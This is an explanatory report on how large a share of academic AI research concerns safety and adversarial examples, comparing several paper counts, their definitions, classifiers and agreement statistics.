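# How much academic AI research is about safety, and how much of that studies adversarial examples rather than plausible threats

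## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether because they malfunction, because someone misuses them or because their developers lose control of them. It overlaps with computer security and AI ethics, and researchers disagree about its boundaries. Critics often complain both that very little AI research concerns safety and that much of the safety research studies adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has designed to make a model err. They add that hardly anyone is likely to carry out the attacks in these papers.

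The complaint about size appears in two prominent papers. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts the share at about 2% of papers at the top machine learning venues. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) closely matches the complaint about adversarial examples. It reports on a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. It says that adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them, makes up less than 1% of academic AI research "by some counts", and that this work leans heavily toward a few attack types, such as adversarial examples, "that may not represent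 plausible real-world attack scenarios".

That statement is weaker than the popular version because it concerns a security subfield that studies attacks. A concentration on one kind of attack there is little evidence about safety research as a whole, and AI safety is broader than AI security, as an endnote in the report cautions. The figures are also less independent than they look, because both Bengio and colleagues and Musser and colleagues cite *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a 2022 CSET brief by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya.

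### Four propositions

Taken apart, the claim contains four propositions:

1. Safety is a small share of AI research.
2. Adversarial examples are a large share of safety research.
3. The adversarial examples that researchers study are not plausible threats.
4. The focus on them therefore leaves more important attacks neglected.

Any one of these could be true while the other three are false. Safety might be only 2% of AI research, with hardly any of it on adversarial examples, those few examples modelled on tricks that criminals already use, and every other attack getting enough study. Or safety might be a third of AI research and adversarial examples half of safety, but that heavy focus would be reasonable if the examples were copied from real attacks and enough researchers studied everything else. Or the examples might be wholly unrealistic but fill only a dozen papers a year in a large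 field, which would be harmless.

Neglect is the hardest part of the claim to imagine being true on its own, because it follows a "therefore". It could still be true if safety were a large field, a tenth of it studied adversarial examples, and all of those examples were realistic attempts to get past spam filters. If that tenth included nearly everyone with the training to study how thieves extract private data from a model, and data theft did more damage than spam, the focus on adversarial examples would leave a more important attack neglected.

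The inference can also fail in the other direction. Safety could be a small share of AI research, dominated by unrealistic adversarial examples, without that focus taking any work away from other attacks, because researchers who gave up adversarial examples might turn to making models faster instead. The propositions therefore need different kinds of evidence. Counting papers can help estimate the two shares, but plausibility depends on what real attackers want and do, and neglect depends on what researchers would have done otherwise, which paper counts alone can't show.

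### Models, attacks and papers

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "stop sign". The function contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds in one example after another, compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, so no programmer writes the model's rules. As a result, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argue in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, people cannot easily read what the weights encode, and a short code patch will not make such a system free of errors.

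This report calls a model narrow if it does a single task, such as classifying images. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text and handle many tasks. Musser and colleagues distinguish the model, meaning only the trained parameters, from the AI system around it. An attack that fools the model can still fail against the system, which includes sensors, hardware, hand-written rules and the software that prepares the input.

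In one adversarial example, a 2018 result that Musser and colleagues describe, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made a vision model of the kind used in self-driving cars read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Whether anyone should worry about this depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The threat model for a bicycle lock, for example, might describe a thief who wants the bicycle, does not have the key, and may own bolt cutters. This report calls an attack a plausible threat if some real attacker has the motive and means to carry it out and has no easier way to achieve the same end. Under this definition, a burglar picking a front-door lock is not a plausible threat if the window next to the door is open.

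Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where other researchers review each submission and the organisers accept a fraction. Journals also review papers, usually more slowly. A preprint is a manuscript that researchers post on a public server, with no peer review required. Companies and nonprofits also publish reports and blog posts outside these channels.

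### What safety research covers

Hendrycks and colleagues divide safety research into four problems: robustness (making models withstand attacks and unusual events), monitoring (detecting misuse and hidden faults), alignment (getting models to pursue human values that are hard to specify), and systemic safety (using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks). CSET's brief describes AI safety more loosely, as "a fuzzy catch-all".

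Counting safety papers requires a precise definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, developed a broad one with help from CSET staff. It covers research on making AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. That includes work on robustness, such as adversarial examples, as well as work on bias and on explainability (showing why a model gave a certain output). The definition excludes most privacy research. It also excludes research agendas, so *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* would itself ordinarily not count.

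Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, chose a narrow definition, limited to highly capable systems and to dangers such as misuse, loss of control and misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Under Silva's rules a paper on fooling an image classifier goes into a separate class for reliability, while a paper on fooling a language model counts as safety. (A narrow definition and a narrow model have nothing to do with each other.)

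The measured share of safety research depends heavily on where a count draws the line between safety and other work. For 2025, Silva's count gives a safety share of 6.4% and *Brainrot* (2026) gives about 12%, though they cover partly different conferences. Silva also compared labels on the same papers with *Mind the Gap!*, a 2026 count by Roytburg and Miller that used a broad definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva's first screen put 27% in safety, 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and the rest in ethics.

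Anyone who combines the two complaints can therefore end up mixing two definitions of safety. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 papers are about safety under a broad definition, and 20 of those are about fooling image classifiers. Under a narrow definition, 15 are about safety, and none of those are about image classifiers. A critic who says that safety is 1.5% of the field and that a third of it is about fooling image classifiers has taken the first number from the narrow definition and the second from the broad one, so the combined claim is true under neither.

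### Measuring a share

The safety share is the number of papers classed as AI safety in a collection divided by the total number of papers in it. To measure it, a researcher chooses the collection, defines what counts as AI safety, labels every paper and checks the labels.

The measured share of safety research depends on which papers are counted. Silva gathered papers from the main tracks of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, leaving out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. ETO used English-language AI articles from a far wider range of scholarly literature. Neither choice is wrong, but a field that publishes much of its work as preprints and blog posts will look smaller in conference proceedings than it is. The total number of papers also matters when measuring growth. Silva's ten conferences accepted 6,946 usable papers in 2020 and 20,160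 in 2025, so the number of safety papers could have almost tripled without safety's share increasing.

Searching for keywords is the easiest way to label papers, but it can mislabel them when a word has several meanings. Silva notes that "alignment" may refer to matching up two images or to human values, and "bias" to a statistical quantity or a social wrong. A trained classifier, a small model that learns to sort papers from examples, can weigh several clues at once. To build one, ETO had CSET staff label a sample of articles by hand, wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues such as the year of publication, and kept the rules that reached at least 74% precision against the hand labels. ETO then used those rules to roughly label a larger set of articles and trained the classifier on the results. After testing the classifier on articles it had set aside, ETO ran it over the full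 collection.

The newest method is to give a language model the definitions and have it classify each paper by its title and abstract. Silva did this in two passes. The first sorted all 69,290 papers and marked 3,172 as safety. The second used a longer prompt to recheck those and kept 2,182, dropping papers in which safety was only a side note.

### How labelling errors distort a count

Precision is the proportion of papers labelled "safety" that are about safety. Recall is the proportion of papers about safety that are labelled "safety". A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, labelling every paper "safety" gives perfect recall but very low precision. The false-positive rate is the proportion of papers on other subjects that are wrongly labelled "safety".

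In an invented example, a careful expert applying the definition would judge 200 of 10,000 papers to be about safety, and a classifier has 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

| | Labelled safety | Labelled other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safety | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Truly other | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 356 | 9,644 | 10,000 |

The classifier correctly labels 160 of the 200 safety papers, but it also labels 2% of the other 9,800, or 196 papers, as safety. It therefore counts 356 safety papers, or 3.6% of the total, when the true share is 2%. Its precision is 160 out of 356, or 45%, so more than half of the papers it labels as safety are about something else, even though it labels 97.6% of all papers correctly. When a class is rare, even a small error rate on the remaining papers can produce more false positives than true positives.

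The size of the error changes with the true share. If none of the 10,000 papers concerned safety, the same classifier would still label 2% of them as safety papers. If 2,000 did, it would correctly label 1,600 of them and mistakenly add 160 others, for a reported share of 17.6% instead of 20%. It would also understate growth, because a doubling from 1% to 2% would appear as a rise from 2.8% to 3.6%. When the error rates are known, the true share equals the reported share minus the false-positive rate, divided by recall minus the false-positive rate. For a reported share of 3.56%, this gives (0.0356 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.02, or 2%.

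In practice nobody has the true labels for a whole collection, so researchers have two people or two models label the same sample and see how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them. Two raters who each called 98% of papers "other" at random would agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

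Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree on everything. By the usual convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. The invented classifier and the expert agree on 97.6% of papers, but they would agree on 94.6% by chance alone, so their kappa is 0.56, which is only moderate.

Kappa drops sharply when one label dominates, even if the raters seldom differ. Silva had a second language model repeat part of the work. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to stay in the count, but kappa was 0.46, partly because 77% of the papers were judged central enough. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure less sensitive to this kind of imbalance,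 was 0.79.

Two models can agree on a wrong label, so one of the study's authors read the papers on which they had disagreed. In 30 disagreements over the first screen, the author sided with the study's labels 12 times. The other 18 were papers that the screen had kept but should have dropped. Silva had designed the screen to favour recall, leaving the second pass to remove the surplus. In 34 disagreements over what the second pass should keep, the author sided with the study 29 times. This check would have missed any papers that both models mislabelled in the same way.

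## Counts that use a broad definition of safety

Early counts of safety papers relied on keywords. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases of scholarly literature for work from 1985 to 2019, with separate queries for topics such as explainability, fairness, privacy and AI policy. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic, but it is unknown how many relevant papers the queries missed. They found rapid growth from 2015, driven mainly by work on making models easier to interpret, and no significant amount of work on AI policy before 2018. They did not compare their totals with the number of AI papers overall, so the paper does not give the share of AI research that is about safety.

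Their keyword searches could also miss relevant papers and match irrelevant ones. For adversarial robustness, they searched only for "adversarial examples", which misses papers that use another term. Most queries covered every field of a database record, so a passing mention could be enough for a match. The papers they found listed fuzzy systems as a keyword 929 times and genetic algorithms 738 times, and the journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Much of this was probably ordinary work on prediction tools that its authors happened to call interpretable.

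### The Emerging Technology Observatory's definition

ETO began with a written definition that a person could apply by reading an article. It describes safety research as work "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" and do so "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Because the definition includes real-world conditions, it covers research on two problems that may affect a model that does well in the laboratory: it may receive different data once people use it, or someone may feed it malicious inputs.

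Besides adversarial inputs, explainability and bias, ETO's definition covers noisy or corrupted data and distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It also covers alignment with human values and intentions, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. The list includes some less obvious topics too, such as training for the people who use AI systems, and systems that can interact or coordinate effectively with humans.

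Besides most privacy research and research agendas, ETO excludes theoretical arguments about what fairness is, the use of AI against dangers that exist independently of it (such as crime), and studies of safety research itself. Policy research is less likely to qualify, because it generally concerns developers' incentives rather than how to build or deploy a safe system. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does, so an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments would not qualify. A broad definition can therefore include a study of bias in a hiring tool but exclude work that people worried about catastrophe consider very important.

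ETO's rules count some research on fairness as safety research. Suppose that researchers audit a bank's credit-scoring model and find that it turns down qualified applicants of one race more often than those of other races. The rules presume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that the model's designers do not intend it to discriminate illegally, so the discrimination is a failure to work as intended and the audit counts as safety research. A philosophical paper on whether the bank should equalise approval rates or error rates would probably not count, because it is about what fairness requires and not about a system failing to work as intended.

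ETO excludes general improvements in accuracy from safety research and is wary of papers that rely on benchmark scores to make their case. A paper presenting a medical classifier that finds more tumours than its predecessor on a standard set of scans therefore probably wouldn't count, even though the classifier might save lives. A paper that studied why a classifier trained on scans from one hospital failed on scans from another would count, because it would be about distribution shift.

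The same goes for perception software in self-driving cars, which works out what is around the car. A paper that improves pedestrian detection on a benchmark probably doesn't count as safety research, while one on keeping the detector working in fog does. A paper on a system that warns drowsy drivers probably doesn't count either, since drowsy driving was a danger before AI.

These verdicts depend on a paper's main subject, which depends partly on how its authors present the work. The engineers who improved pedestrian detection might have done so by adding foggy pictures to the training data. They could describe the detector as more accurate or as robust to bad weather, and only the second description clearly meets the definition. ETO tells its annotators to leave out articles whose subject is unclear.

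### From the definition to a percentage

ETO trained its classifier because nobody could apply this definition by hand to more than a million articles. Simple rules called labelling functions gave the training articles rough, or "weak", labels. One function might mark any article that contains the phrase "reward hacking" as safety. The functions had a minimum precision of 74%, so up to 26 of every 100 articles that a function marked as safety could be about something else.

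The 74% is the minimum for the individual rules, and the finished classifier may be better or worse. Training on many weak labels can cancel out mistakes that only one rule makes, but the classifier will probably learn mistakes that several rules share. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* acknowledges that the model sometimes produces false positives. Wrongly marking 1% of 1.2 million articles as safety research would add about 12,000 to the count.

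ETO ran the classifier on the English-language AI articles in its Merged Academic Corpus, which holds over 260 million publications from six databases, according to CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. The 2% seems to be rounded down, because ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles for the same years, which would make the share 2.5%. Computer vision made up 32% of AI research, robotics 15% and language processing 11%.

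The 2% is also an average over years in which safety research grew much faster than the rest of the field. ETO reports that the yearly number of safety articles rose by 315% from 2017 to 2022, while the number of AI articles rose by 121%. The safety share in 2022 was therefore about 1.9 times the share in 2017 (4.15 divided by 2.21). When ETO updated the count to cover 2018 to 2023, it found about 45,000 safety articles, still about 2% of AI research, and explained that AI research as a whole was growing too. But the two periods overlap in five of their six years, which makes any change look slow.

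Figures from ETO's Research Almanac imply that a little under 3% of AI articles are about safety. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that the newest edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO's *ai safety* page lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO also reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million AI articles. Because both estimates rest on rounded percentages, the safety share could be between about 2.6% and 3.1%.

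### Differences between countries

The share is higher in the United States. The news site Semafor, which saw the first ETO study before its release, reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% for China. ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022 fit this pattern:

| Authors' country or region | Share of all AI articles | Share of AI safety articles |
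|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 40% |
| China | 25% | 12% |
| Europe | 17% | 19% |

American authors contributed to safety articles at more than twice the rate expected from their share of AI research, and Chinese authors at about half the expected rate. The Chinese figure needs particular care because the count covers only articles with an English title or abstract, according to ETO's *Documentation*. This limit would not matter if Chinese researchers published the same share of their safety work in Chinese as of their other AI work. If that share were higher for safety work, the 1% would be too low.

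Comparing editions of the count is riskier still. Much of the apparent drop in the American share of safety research is probably not real. The share was 40% in the first edition, 30% in the next and 21% in the newest. The 30% was of 45,000 articles, which makes 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, but the newest edition has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. Moving the period forward a year should have raised the number, because American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO says the corpus now has more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which could explain the discrepancy. This change to the corpus is also a reason not to read much into the rise in the worldwide safety share from 2% to nearly 3%.

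### What a broad count can track

A broad definition is useful for measuring how much work goes into making AI reliable in its current uses. A hospital that buys a tumour detector, for example, needs research on distribution shift whether or not AI systems will one day escape human control. With a broad definition, people counting papers also don't have to decide which systems are advanced enough to be dangerous, a threshold that changes every year.

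ETO's broad count also gives a rough ceiling for narrower kinds of safety research. If safety is under 3% of a collection even when bias and explainability count, the narrower kinds are probably a smaller share of that collection. The ceiling doesn't apply to other collections. Silva's narrow count gave a share of 6.4% for 2025, more than twice ETO's, because it covered ten selected conferences in a recent year instead of six years of English-language research of every kind.

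A single broad percentage doesn't show changes in the mix of topics. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers are about safety and 100 of those are about misalignment. If the number on misalignment triples while the number on explaining credit scores falls by 200, the safety share stays at 2%. A reader interested in either topic would miss the change if they looked only at that share.

### Where "1 to 3%" comes from

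The estimate published in *Science* that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety draws on earlier counts. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the CSET brief by Toner and Acharya and to ETO's Almanac page on AI safety, which they consulted in February 2024. The share is under 1% in the brief, and ETO had published a figure of 2%, so the upper end of the range looks like an allowance for error.

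The brief used a different method from ETO's. CSET had grouped the world's research papers into clusters based on which papers cite one another. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a safety keyword, and found 42. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each, kept 13 clusters, and then checked a random sample of papers from those. They dropped clusters in which less than 40% of the sampled papers were relevant, which left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers. That came to 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in clusters made up mostly of AI papers.

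This method counts some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones. CSET estimates that between 12,000 and 13,000 of the 15,197 papers were relevant, which would lower the share to about 0.7%. But the count leaves out safety papers in all the other clusters, and Toner and Acharya searched only for robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to learn what its goal should be from people). They did not search for work on bias, which ETO includes. The gap between 0.8% and 2% is therefore unsurprising, and they call their analysis exploratory.

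The two sources are only partly independent. ETO is part of CSET, both counts draw on CSET's collection of papers, and Acharya also co-wrote the *Science* article. But citation clusters and a trained classifier can go wrong in different ways, so their agreement on a very small share is some evidence for it. Semafor points out that CSET has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. A low figure might suit such a funder, but ETO chose a broad definition, which pushes the figure up. The range in *Science* adds no evidence to the two CSET figures.

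Bengio and colleagues use the estimate to argue that safety research is lagging, and they call on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The 1 to 3% can't be compared directly with that third because it is a share of papers, not money, and a theoretical paper may cost almost nothing while an experiment on a large language model can be very expensive. The estimate also counts many papers on the failures of ordinary classifiers, whereas the article is mainly about powerful systems that act on their own. If safety research on those systems makes up a smaller share than 1 to 3%, the article's argument is stronger, but the estimate is a poor measure of the problem.

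### A count of conference papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted a much more select collection of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available. They wanted to know how often safety researchers and ethics researchers write papers together, rather than what share of papers are about safety, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two groups.

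Roytburg and Miller first kept any paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831 papers. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each paper's title and abstract and judged whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers, or 6.3% of the collection. Roytburg and Miller classed the 2,874 papers with only safety keywords as "pure" safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. Safety papers therefore make up 2.8% of the collection, or 3.4% if the mixed papers are included.

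The 2.8% is close to ETO's figure, but the two definitions cover different papers. ETO would classify the audit of the credit-scoring model as safety, while Roytburg and Miller would classify it as ethics. The share for these conferences would probably be between 2.8% and 6.3% under ETO's definition, since ETO would include many of the papers on bias and exclude most of those on privacy and policy.

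The conferences also differ from one another, as the results of the two filters show:

| Conferences | Papers | After keywords | After language model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 5.7% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 5.1% |
| AAAI (general AI) | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 5.5% |
| Language processing | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
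| AIES, FAccT and SaTML (ethics, fairness and security) | 1,603 | 1,518 | 1,461 | 91% |

The three specialised conferences in the last row supply 23% of the papers that passed both filters but less than 2% of the collection. Without them, safety and ethics papers together would make up about 5% of the collection instead of 6.3%.

The keywords seem to have worked unevenly. They passed 13% of NeurIPS papers but only 6% of ICLR papers, although the two conferences publish similar research. The language model then removed nearly half of the NeurIPS papers that had passed and almost none of the ICLR ones, which brought the final shares close together. But the model could only remove papers, so any ICLR safety papers that the keywords missed were left out of the final count.

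It is hard to tell how many safety papers Roytburg and Miller missed. Their keywords caught 91% of 75 papers they knew to be about safety. However, they had drawn those papers from the same surveys they used to compile the keywords, so the test probably overstates the share of safety papers that the keywords catch. The keywords would be more likely to miss papers from parts of the field that the surveys neglected, so the true count may well be higher than theirs.

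The language model did better when two annotators checked 120 of its decisions. It agreed with one of them on 109 and with the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two annotators, but this appears to be raw agreement, since the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120 papers (92.5%). If the annotators accepted papers about as often as the model did overall, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still very high.

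The division into pure and mixed papers is less reliable, because it depends on word choice. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on explaining a model's decisions could count as pure safety or mixed depending on whether it also used the word "transparency". The safety list includes "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" but not "adversarial examples". A paper on fooling an image classifier was counted only if it also used a listed term, such as "out-of-distribution", so this count probably understates how much safety research concerns adversarial examples.

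## Counts limited to highly capable AI systems

Two counts from 2026 that define safety narrowly both found that slightly more than 6% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 were about safety. That is about three times ETO's 2%, even though a narrow definition includes fewer papers. Most of the discrepancy arises because the counts cover different years, and the safety share at these conferences roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

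### The AI Safety Research Tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset meant to give an overview of the field and help people decide what to work on. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or reliability, which included truthfulness and explainability. The safety class, which covers misalignment and other dangers of the most advanced systems, contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

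| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figure of 8.3% leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. The omission probably doesn't inflate the figure, because the three conferences have similar safety shares. If the share is still rising, adding NeurIPS may even raise the figure.

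The Tracker's creators describe the change since 2019 as a 25-fold increase, but that multiple starts from just nine papers. If the model missed five safety papers in 2019, the true increase was only about 16-fold. An error of that size would barely change the rise in percentage points, from under 1% to over 8%.

Even if all nine papers were mistakes, the model wrongly labelled only about 0.3% of that year's papers as safety. A 2% false-positive rate would have produced about 54 such errors. The rate could be higher in recent years, when many more papers are about language models and mention safety in passing. The post reports no comparison with human labels that would settle this, but its creators have published the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check individual decisions.

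### Silva's two passes

Silva's ten conferences are the Tracker's three, AAAI, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

Silva adopted the narrow definition to criticise it. AI companies use similar definitions in their policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and Silva argues that these definitions leave out racial harm. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its abstract.

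The second pass dropped papers that treated safety only as a side note. It could record an objection to a paper's class but could not change the class, and it did not cover papers that the first pass had rejected.

Deciding what is a side note is the weakest step in the count. Silva's model and the second one, Gemma 4, agreed on 85% of papers, with a kappa of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). These figures imply that the two models would have agreed on about 72% of papers by chance. Since Silva's model kept 77% of the papers it rated, Gemma must have kept about 91%.

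Gemma was therefore much more lenient. If it had kept 91% of the safety papers, Silva would have counted about 2,890 instead of 2,182, and the share for all six years would have been 4.2% instead of 3.1%. These estimates are rough because the agreement figures cover safety and ethics papers together. The human review of the disagreements mostly upheld the labels of Silva's model, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure.

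Silva's conclusion that the growth is real still holds despite this problem, but the size of the growth is less certain. The second pass lowered the share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year, so the share after the first pass must have been roughly 2% in 2020 and 8% in 2025. That is a fourfold rise, compared with thirteenfold after the second pass. The thirteenfold figure may be more accurate, since false positives make growth look slower, but it relies on the step where the two models' results agreed least.

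### Why the agreement is weak corroboration

The two counts are close. For 2020 to 2025, the Tracker gives a safety share of 3.2% and Silva gives 3.1%. In years for which both report a figure, the difference is at most about 0.3 percentage points.

But the two counts were likely to agree anyway. Both used a version of DeepSeek's Flash model to sort papers by title and abstract into four classes with almost the same names. They also covered largely the same papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 40,885 of Silva's 69,290 papers (59%), and the two counts include exactly the same number of papers from those conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Comparing the counts could therefore reveal a mistake in carrying out one of them, but not a flaw in the method they share.

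The agreement makes errors confined to one study less likely, such as a mistake in collecting the papers or a badly worded prompt. It also suggests that neither team skewed its count, since Silva is a critic of the AI safety movement and the Tracker's creators want to help the movement.

Gemma's results are better evidence because Gemma comes from a different model family. In the first pass, it would have put 12.5% of the collection in safety or ethics, compared with 12.1% for Silva's model. But Gemma received the same prompts, so this comparison still tests how consistently models apply the definition, not whether the definition is good.

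### The line between safety and reliability

Silva counts papers on fooling image classifiers as reliability research and papers on fooling language models as safety research. Papers on fooling agents, which can take actions such as sending emails, also count as safety research. A paper on a string of nonsense characters that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb would therefore be a safety paper, even if its mathematics came from earlier work on image classifiers.

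The rule keeps ordinary gains in reliability from counting as progress on the dangers of advanced AI. It also lets the safety share rise when researchers switch to more capable models but keep studying the same problem. Suppose 2% of AI papers each year are about fooling models, and the share of those that target language models grows from 5% in 2020 to 75% in 2025. Research on fooling models would add 0.1 percentage points to the safety share in 2020 and 1.5 points in 2025, even though it stayed at 2% of AI research.

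Some of the growth both teams measured is probably of this kind. How much is unclear, because Silva gives yearly shares for safety and ethics but not for reliability, which might have shrunk as safety grew. The switch still matters in practice, because a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb, or an agent that sends someone's private files to a stranger, can do damage that a mislabelled photograph can't.

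Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason, even if the research uses a toy model. This is a large exception to the focus on highly capable systems, because interpretability is the biggest subfield in both counts. Papers on social bias in language models usually count as ethics, unless they treat bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Training methods that protect privacy also count as ethics, but attacks that extract private data from a large language model count as safety.

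### The same papers under two definitions

Silva's comparison with Roytburg and Miller's broad count also covered the explainability and ethics papers in that count. Of 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies covered, 4,317 had a matching title in Silva's collection. The table shows how Silva had classified the matching papers in the first pass.

| Roytburg and Miller's class | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
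|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

The two studies mostly agree about ethics, but Silva counted only about 510 of Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers as safety. Silva attributes the difference to definitions, since Roytburg and Miller include robustness, measuring uncertainty and formal verification. That explains well why 31.0% of the papers fell under reliability, where those topics belong under Silva's rules.

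A broader definition of safety doesn't explain the 32.1% in general machine learning. Adding Silva's reliability class to safety recovers only 58% of the 1,882 papers. According to Silva, the papers in general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, which trains a system to stay close to choices that its data support. But Roytburg and Miller's language model had classified these papers as mainly about safety or ethics, and their annotators had agreed with more than 90% of its classifications in a sample. So the studies differ in their labelling of papers as well as their definitions of safety.

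The comparison in the other direction suggests that Roytburg and Miller missed many papers that count as safety even under a narrow definition. Silva's first pass put 3,172 papers in safety, and only about 680 of them are among the matched papers. Of the rest, about 700 could be missing because Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, and at most 1,129 because title matching failed. Even if both numbers are that high, their keywords or their language model must have rejected more than 600 papers.

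### Why a narrow definition can give a larger share than ETO's 2%

The 6% and 2% figures are based on different years, collections of papers and definitions of safety. The difference in years is the easiest to adjust for, because the Tracker's yearly figures can be added up over nearly the same periods as ETO's.

| Period | Tracker: narrow definition, three conferences | ETO: broad definition, English-language AI articles |
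|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 0.7% (from 2019) | 2% to 2.5% |
| 2018–2023 | 0.9% (from 2019) | about 2% |
| 2019–2024 | 1.9% | 2.6% to 3.1% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | no figure |

In every period that both counts cover, the narrow definition gives the smaller share. Silva's figures show the same pattern, with a safety share of about 0.7% for 2020 to 2022. The narrow share looks larger only if one compares its 2025 figure with ETO's average over earlier years.

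The second difference is which papers each source counts. ETO's figures imply about 2 million AI articles from 2019 to 2024, while the Tracker's three conferences accepted 31,566 papers in those years, or 1.6% as many. The conferences therefore have almost no effect on ETO's safety share. If safety had made up 6% of their papers instead of 1.9%, ETO's share would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

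ETO's collection also includes much applied work, such as systems that read medical scans or steer robots. Some of it counts as safety under ETO's definition, but most of it probably aims to improve performance on a task. Researchers who study the dangers of large language models have good reason to submit their work to the conferences where the models' developers publish. A wider collection therefore probably has a lower share of safety papers, whichever definition is used.

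ETO's broad definition should have the opposite effect, raising the share in any one collection. For the years up to 2022, ETO's share is about three times the Tracker's. If the wider collection lowers ETO's share, the broad definition on its own must raise it more than threefold. The exact size of each effect can't be calculated from these figures, because ETO did not report a share for the three conferences alone and neither of the narrow counts covers the wider literature.

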